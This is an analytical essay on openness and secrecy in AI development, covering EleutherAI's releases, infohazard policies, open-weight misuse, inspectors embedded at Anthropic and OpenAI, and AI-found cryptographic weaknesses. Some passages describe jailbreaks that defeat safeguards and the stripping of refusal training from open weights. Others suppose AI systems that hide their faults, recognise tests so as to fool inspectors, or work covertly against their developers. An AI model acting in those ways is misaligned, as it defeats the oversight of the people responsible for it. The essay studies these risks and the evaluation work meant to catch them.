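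The second reason held up well for rich organizations but less well for everyone else. By the end of 2022, the largest public model was as big as GPT-3, and GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth in size. EleutherAI argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build a model as big as GPT-3, just about anyone could, but it never trained one. Its largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about a ninth the size of GPT-3 and came out some twenty months later.

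*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates how much time other groups would have saved with OpenAI's training code. EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (90% range of one to six months), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its GPT-3-sized model, two weeks sooner (range of one to six weeks). These estimates are one researcher's judgements and the ranges are wide, but they fit Commey's point that withholding mostly delays the people with the fewest resources.

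EleutherAI was not much worried about misuse by individuals. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper released with the model, argues that the companies and governments able to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual". It also argues that the release would do little to speed up the AI race, since the leading laboratories already had stronger models. But the paper adds that its case depends on the circumstances of this release, and it urges anyone with a more powerful model to reconsider the case for releasing it.

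### What they held back

EleutherAI did not commit to releasing every model. In its essay on releasing models, it said it would not release, for example, a model with a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times the size of GPT-3, because no one could know what such a model might do.

Leahy said in 2022 that the group had also discovered at least two ways to make models more capable before anyone else, and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The group published the idea later. Google researchers described it in January 2022, so EleutherAI's silence can't have delayed it by more than about eighteen months. There is little evidence for this account besides Leahy's word, and claims to have kept a secret are generally hard to verify.

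Some releases were delayed for reasons other than caution. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo weights sat on a hard drive for months because the team regarded them as practice for something bigger and forgot about them.

It is also hard to keep a secret on a public chat server. Phang and colleagues wrote that EleutherAI could think carefully about releasing a model, but couldn't scrutinize every conversation as closely, and relied on members to be responsible. A member who came across a dangerous idea would often have mentioned it before anyone could decide whether to share it.

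### Conjecture's rules

In 2022 Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a London-based company, with Gabriel Alfour. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* lists investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Leahy wanted to pay people to do the boring work that volunteers avoided, and to have more control over what became public. He said his view of open source had not changed, since EleutherAI had always decided case by case, and EleutherAI carried on as before.

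Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is concerned with information that could bring AGI sooner, such as a faster way to train a model. Even the fact that Conjecture was interested in a published technique could count, because it might draw attention to it. The policy sorts projects into three levels:

- *Secret* projects have a written list of named people who may know about them. Staff can tell a colleague that they work on something secret, but nothing more.
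- *Private* projects are open to particular groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory.
- *Public* projects are open to everyone, and the policy warns that nobody can take the information back.

At Conjecture, any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret. A private project can be published only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, among others, as one of these outsiders. Anyone, including a founder, who leaks on purpose loses their job.

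The company explained the need-to-know rule with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. If five people know, the chance rises to 77%. This is the many-launchers formula applied to leakers.

But five people are less likely than thirty to spot a mistake, and Conjecture acknowledged that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot". The outside advisers could block publication, but nobody outside the company could stop it from keeping too much secret. Leahy had access to every secret, could veto new members of a secret project, and decided whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the one accused, in which case Alfour would decide. Conjecture published the policy so that others could hold it to the rules. Outsiders can judge whether the rules are sensible, but they can't see whether anyone follows them.

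### What researchers have found with open models

EleutherAI's main argument for release was that safety researchers would use the models, and they did. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training text word for word, which is a privacy problem if the text includes personal details. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in its training data, which suggests that some of its apparent skill was memorization. *GPT-NeoX-20B* asks whether the same was true of GPT-3, but could not answer the question because OpenAI had not released the training data.

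Pythia was built for this kind of work. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained 16 models in eight sizes, feeding all those in each of two sets the same text in the same order. They saved each model at 154 points during training and published everything, so a researcher can look up what a model had read by any given moment and see what it had learned. They reported three early results:

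- They went back to a saved copy and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models then showed less gender bias on the test they were targeting.
- A passage's position in the training data made no difference to how likely a model was to memorize it. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by putting it early or late.
- In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the data, but only after about 45% of training.

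The first experiment needed the training data, the training code and a partially trained model as well as the final weights. Most companies that release open weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, keep at least some of the other materials private, so outsiders can examine the finished model but can't easily study how training shaped it.

These findings are useful, and most of them required access to the models. But they fall short of what Hibbard and Goertzel hoped for, because in none of them did an outsider find a dangerous fault in time for the builders to fix it. They are closer to basic science, which may help people find such faults later.

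### How many people look

Nobody appears to have properly measured how much people inspect open models. EleutherAI counts more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 papers from its research. Downloads are a bad measure because most people who download a model want to use it rather than inspect it, and the papers include EleutherAI's own.

In late 2021 EleutherAI made the live charts of GPT-NeoX-20B's training public without announcing them, partly to see who was watching. The first person to notice seems to have been an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone else ignored for over a week. EleutherAI also offered half-trained versions of the model to anyone who asked, and received "zero serious requests". When it released the Pythia models, two papers cited them within a week and about a dozen people wrote in.

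The difference probably comes from how much effort each model took to use. Pythia had tools, documentation and small models that a student could run. GPT-NeoX-20B needed two high-end gaming cards just to produce text, and far more to retrain. Some releases are even harder to use. EleutherAI wanted to compare GPT-NeoX-20B with Megatron-11B, whose weights were public, but the published code didn't work and the team never got the model running. Visitors to OpenCog had the same trouble with a much smaller program.

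Outsiders who only read a developer's test scores can easily be misled. EleutherAI found that on one multiple-choice test, grading a model on the text of the answer instead of its letter raised the score about as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. It also published scores for GPT-NeoX-20B that were too low because of a bug in how it had merged the model's files. It caught the bug itself, but still gets questions from people who remember the wrong scores. Releasing the weights has the advantage that anyone can rerun such tests, but this only helps if someone does.

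### Marginal risk

Atkins told Yudkowsky in 2000 that pieces of his project would add little to the disruption that companies were already causing. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this sort of argument into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). To judge an open model, an assessor should:

1. Specify the harm, including who would do it and how.
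2. Estimate how much of it happens already without open models.
3. List the defences that exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Comparing a model with what is already available rules out some bad arguments on both sides. Showing that a model will explain something dangerous isn't enough if a library book explains it equally well, and saying that the information is on the internet isn't enough if the model makes it much easier to use. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

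An open model can add risk even when it is no more capable than a closed one, because nobody can cut off access for people who misuse it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that small additions to risk also accumulate. If each new release raises the existing risk by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor. If developers compare their models only with one another's latest, nobody is responsible for the total. Nobody can recall released weights, so a later developer can't undo an earlier one's mistake.

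Assessors can also miss what people will combine a model with. In July 2021 OpenAI released some image generators it had tested. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI considered them safe to publish because they could draw only a fixed set of categories. Within six days Katherine Crowson, an artist and programmer in EleutherAI's circle, had paired them with CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The risk came from this combination, which could draw almost anything a user described.

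### What people have done with open models

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can remove that training, and the developer cannot see or stop them.

The clearest harm so far involves images. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt searched two popular model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 modified image models that imitate particular real people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models targeted women, and many were evidently meant for sexual images. The researchers counted models and downloads, so the figures don't show how many images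 people made or how many victims there were. Even so, it's hard to believe that anything like this would have happened through a service that could ban its users.

Sexual deepfakes are a problem for EleutherAI's 2021 argument because the harm comes from a great many ordinary users who could never have trained an image model themselves. The argument assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that those people would get the technology regardless. That may be right for state propaganda or biological weapons.

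The evidence about text models is weaker. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known ransomware to use a language model, an open one from OpenAI running on the attacker's side. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But the test measured how often the models complied, not how useful their answers would be to a criminal, and an American agency has some interest in how Chinese products look.

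The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, in discussing DeepSeek-R1, that better reasoning makes safeguard failures more dangerous, because a model that can plan is more useful to an attacker. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the amount of risk that open models add over closed ones as unknown. The record therefore supports confident statements about image abuse and not much else. The lack of known catastrophes from open text models is mildly reassuring about the models of the past few years, but it is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

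### Removing knowledge before training

If users can strip out a model's refusals, a developer might instead keep it from learning the dangerous material. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. An automatic search flagged suspicious documents, and a separate model selected which to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

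The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and about as well on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing material, but the filtering remained effective through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

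This is probably the best news for open weights in recent years, but it has several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it, for example through a search tool.
- The models were small. A much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its scientific knowledge.
- Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialized facts. It would do little about fraud or propaganda, which mostly take ordinary writing ability.
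- It has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

Filtering also relies on every developer of a strong open model doing it. If one developer released an unfiltered model of similar ability, an attacker could use that instead. The November 2025 safety report update called filtering promising but judged the safeguards for open-weight models immature overall.

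### Bengio's argument about AGI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has long supported open source for ordinary software and research, but in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) he made an exception for AGI. He argued that nobody yet knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend, let alone how to stop a malicious owner from changing its aims. He asked whether it would be best to share the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and said that anyone who found the answer obvious should "think twice" about publishing an AGI's algorithms and parameters.

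A reader on LessWrong replied that the answer isn't obvious, because the US National Institutes of Health publishes the smallpox genome. Vaccine researchers and others use such data. Bengio's supporters would have to show either that publishing the genome is a mistake or that sharing AGI is more dangerous. Another reader thought publishing it was a mistake but conceded that most scientists disagreed.

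The reply is a good answer to the analogy as Bengio put it, but it works much better for algorithms than for trained weights. Someone who downloads a virus's genome still needs a laboratory, materials and rare skills, all of which governments can monitor. An AGI's algorithms are like the genome, but its trained weights are closer to the virus itself, because the expensive work is already done.

EleutherAI's best answer to Bengio is that companies and governments are the most able to do large-scale harm. Anyone who gives this argument much weight faces the same question Alexander and Hibbard disagreed about in 2016. Still, Bengio and EleutherAI are closer than they look, because EleutherAI also said it would not publish a model far beyond anything people had studied. Both would presumably keep the first AGI closed, but they would disagree about how long to wait before releasing one.

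If open models follow closed ones by a few months, a single group may be unable to keep AGI weights private, because every developer near the frontier, in China as well as the United States, would have to agree to withhold its weights.

### Distillation and dependence on Chinese models

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the age of their data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) and *Open Technical Problems* both give six to twelve months, but they rely largely on measurements from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's four-month average, from May 2026, is more recent than those measurements, but it comes from benchmarks and may understate the gap.

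American officials think Chinese companies closed some of the gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Developers everywhere do use it, including on their own models, and it isn't in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, so a company that did this at scale would have broken an agreement even if it broke no law. One US official told Reuters that distillation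 was the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published enough evidence to settle which is right.

Either way, this free-riding exploited closed models. Keeping the weights private stops people from copying a model exactly, but anyone who sells a model's answers is also selling training material. A company can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious accounts, though strict limits would also annoy honest customers. If the copier publishes its own weights, some of the original model's ability becomes free to everyone, including people the original developer had banned.

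American companies are among those that have benefited from open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative.

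A company that uses an open model depends less on the developer than one that uses a hosted service. If it runs the weights on its own servers, it doesn't send its data to China, and the developer can't raise the price or switch the model off. But the developer can stop releasing new versions or start charging for them, and by then the company may have built its products around the old one. The model may also contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. A company with the weights can look for this, but current methods can't rule it out, and a company that chose the model to save money may not pay anyone to look.

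## Secret research and inspection by outsiders

A company can examine an open model it downloads, but when a developer keeps its research private, outsiders have to rely on what the developer tells them. MIRI made secrecy its default in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept most of their work from the public but showed some of it to inspectors.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in its *2018 update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result to themselves unless they decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. They could also share it with a chosen group, such as another closed safety team.

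Yudkowsky's reasons for closing SIAI's project in 2000 and 2001 were mostly about labour and engineering. Soares was more worried about *information hazards*, Bostrom's term for risks that arise from spreading true information. The information may be detailed data, such as the smallpox genome, or just an idea, such as the discovery that making a language model bigger makes it better. Drawing attention to something already public can also be hazardous, as Conjecture acknowledged in its policy.

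Those hazards are fairly easy to recognize, but Soares also feared hazards that nobody could recognize yet. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, so publishing it is safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it heavily when they invented the methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's theory of safe AI would resemble, and thought it could take years to find out.

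This is a reason to delay publishing almost any good theory of intelligence, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify ending the delay. Soares accepted that the danger was smaller if existing methods were already close to AGI, because nobody would have time to turn MIRI's theory into a more capable system. Those methods have improved so quickly since 2018 that publishing was probably less dangerous than he feared.

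His other reasons were practical. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings where they knew nothing would leave the room. Writing for outsiders also took time, as Yudkowsky had complained to Tymes in 2001, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-finished thoughts. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Maxwell, however, could do this only because he could read Faraday's work.

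Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were. It would get less feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere, and donors would have less information about its work. He said MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because money was less scarce than it had been.

MIRI kept recruiting at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, including the well-known programmer Edward Kmett, and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. The policy was only six months old, so this is weak evidence of its effect on recruitment. MIRI also allowed exceptions, and one researcher who joined from an internship at OpenAI announced that their work would stay public by default.

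In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had been most excited about, and its leaders began looking for more promising ones. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research, although Soares had written in 2018 that outreach was not its comparative advantage. Secrecy may not have been the cause, since the problem was very hard and people who worked on it in public had not solved it either. But MIRI never released most of the work, so outsiders can't tell whether an early critic would have spotted what was going wrong.

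### The case against training AGI in secret

The research MIRI kept secret was theoretical. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered what would happen if a company hid a working AGI. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability. He expected them to keep an AGI secret for longer, while using it to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, a shutdown and faster competition.

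In Kokotajlo's scenario, the company's leaders, a few internal teams and some officials around the US president know about the research, but Congress, outside scientists and the public don't. He thought the leaders would bring in the president partly to protect themselves, since a president who was already involved would regard a whistle-blower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo worried about both errors and abuses. Some faulty AIs misbehave openly, which gives their builders a chance to fix them. Others try to hide the fault, and a single case could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its builders. A few dozen people would have to judge whether an AI's good behaviour was genuine, at a company with strong incentives to believe that it was. If the AI did obey its owners, they could use it to seize power. He also described a less extreme temptation, in which leaders who had made reckless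 decisions ask the AI how to avoid being tried for them.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind because he came to believe that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would find out about secret research anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

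In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. This concern about announcing results is partly answered if rivals already know them through spying, because an announcement then mostly informs people outside the race, who may be able to slow it down. But spies may learn only roughly how capable a team is, and a competitor could still learn from a precise published score that the leader was within reach.

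He proposed four kinds of disclosure:

- Once its models reached a set level on certain tests, a company would publish the best scores of the models it was using internally.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to those models through an online service.
- The company would publish a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that it was not endangering the public, and invite comments.
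- Employees could criticize the safety case in public without getting approval first.

None of this involves releasing code or weights, so it is consistent with the distinction Krakovna made in 2016 between transparency and open code. The second item is the riskiest, because some of those ten thousand researchers could use the models' answers for distillation.

Inspection by outsiders can make a model's flaws much more likely to be found. Suppose each person who studies a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently, thirty insiders have about a 3% chance of finding it, while ten thousand researchers are almost certain to. However, if they all use similar tests, an AI that recognizes those tests and behaves well during them could fool nearly everyone.

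One reader objected that disclosure would not spread power, because whoever chose the AGI's goals would still hold it. A government that learned about the AGI could take it over, and nobody has a reliable way to combine everyone's wishes into a set of goals. Kokotajlo had already conceded that the same small group would make the decisions. His proposal would give other people the information to object, but, as with Hibbard's open designs, they would need some legal power to make their objections count.

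### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work inside their companies. Evaluators had previously done most of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is inadequate. A model can do harm before then, while the company is using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't learn about from the model. And models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

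On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. METR could see that material and report its conclusions. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions.

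A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors and gave each a narrower job:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
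- Transluce, which develops tools for studying AI behaviour, is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can make improvements.

All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These terms differ from Anthropic's and from those METR worked under earlier in the year.

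| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | What the company can keep out of their reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Anything, including the entire review, though Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal data and documents, and interviews with staff | Non-public information, but METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings |
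| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Confidential information, though not just because it is unfavourable, and some of what staff say |

The most troubling rule covers conversations with employees. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also means that when a worried employee reveals a problem and there is no other proof, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

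Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but thought they fell short of a promise Sam Altman had made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. By 4 December Apollo was also complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo thought this might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

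### Evidence that only the inspectors saw

METR's reports on Anthropic show how misleading the public evidence can be. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote an internal risk report and published a redacted version, concluding that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

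Outside reviewers saw examples missing from the public version of the report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have reached that judgement because they didn't have the examples.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close that guess was to two.

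In November METR published the first results of its work inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

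Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the acceleration study, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, which is far better than letting readers think they had seen everything. But readers still can't check how METR weighed evidence that it said had several plausible interpretations. Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

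People who have only the public documents should therefore treat them as a selection made by a company with an interest in the result. In both cases, the private evidence was less reassuring. Two cases from one company can't establish how large the gap usually is, and it may be larger at companies that admit no inspectors. It would be reasonable to give an inspector's overall judgement more weight than the company's, though the inspector can also be wrong.

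In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that inspectors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Published evidence lets scientists outside the industry reach their own conclusions, other companies copy safety measures that work, and everyone see which inspectors are good. Anthropic's redactions hindered all three, although METR wanted to share more.

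### What state laws require

These inspections are voluntary. Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose some information. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, sets out most of the requirements:

- **California** has required developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistle-blowers.
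- **New York** will apply similar rules from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- **Illinois** has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

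A safety framework sets out how a company plans to handle dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can hold the company to it, but it gives them little evidence of whether the company follows it. California also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The independent audits required in Illinois could provide some of the missing evidence. The New York law may depend more on embarrassment than on fines, because a million dollars is a small penalty for a company with revenue of $500 million or more.

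### Inspectors who depend on the inspected

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the comparison a malicious lie. Bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

The newsletter also questions METR's independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges traced part of METR's funding to a donor whose main backers had invested in Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

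Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its reports on the August risk report. In those reports, METR criticized Anthropic's monitoring and questioned whether the company's models had crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to believe that METR was simply protecting its friends. But an inspector can be honest about what it finds and still hesitate to demand more access, especially if it could lose the access it has. METR staffed the acceleration study with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. That may be enough work to estimate one number, but it is nowhere near enough to supervise a company.

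METR said in an undated post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. But politicians and customers may hear "independent evaluators" and assume that somebody has the power to stop a dangerous project. An audit required by law is harder for a company to call off than a voluntary one. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do with accountants, the auditors will still depend on them to some extent.

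### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The finding was plainly an information hazard. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

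The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Withholding the methods makes more sense here than it did for MIRI, because the harm is specific and a replacement already exists. People can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Knowing which algorithms were affected would help them decide which systems to replace first, but it would also help attackers decide what to study. Attackers learn that there is something to find even if the announcement gives no details.

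The public does not have to rely entirely on the two companies. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The inspectors were again selected outsiders, but they work for a government and have nothing to gain from either company's reputation. Intelligence agencies do have their own interest, since they may want to use such weaknesses as well as fix them.

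The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

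The announcement supports her argument. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third group could too, and it might not tell anyone. A pause at Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop that group, and would leave defenders knowing less. Her argument is weaker as a reason to publish the methods quickly, because even if others eventually find them, a delay of some months gives hospitals, banks and governments time to replace their software.

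Outsiders can sometimes check a claim like this without learning the method. If an attack is practical, they can set a problem that only someone with the attack could solve, although the choice of problem would reveal which algorithm was weak. In the 1980s Goldwasser helped invent a more general technique, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Nobody has an equivalent for showing that a secret AGI is safe, partly because nobody has specified exactly what the proof would have to establish.
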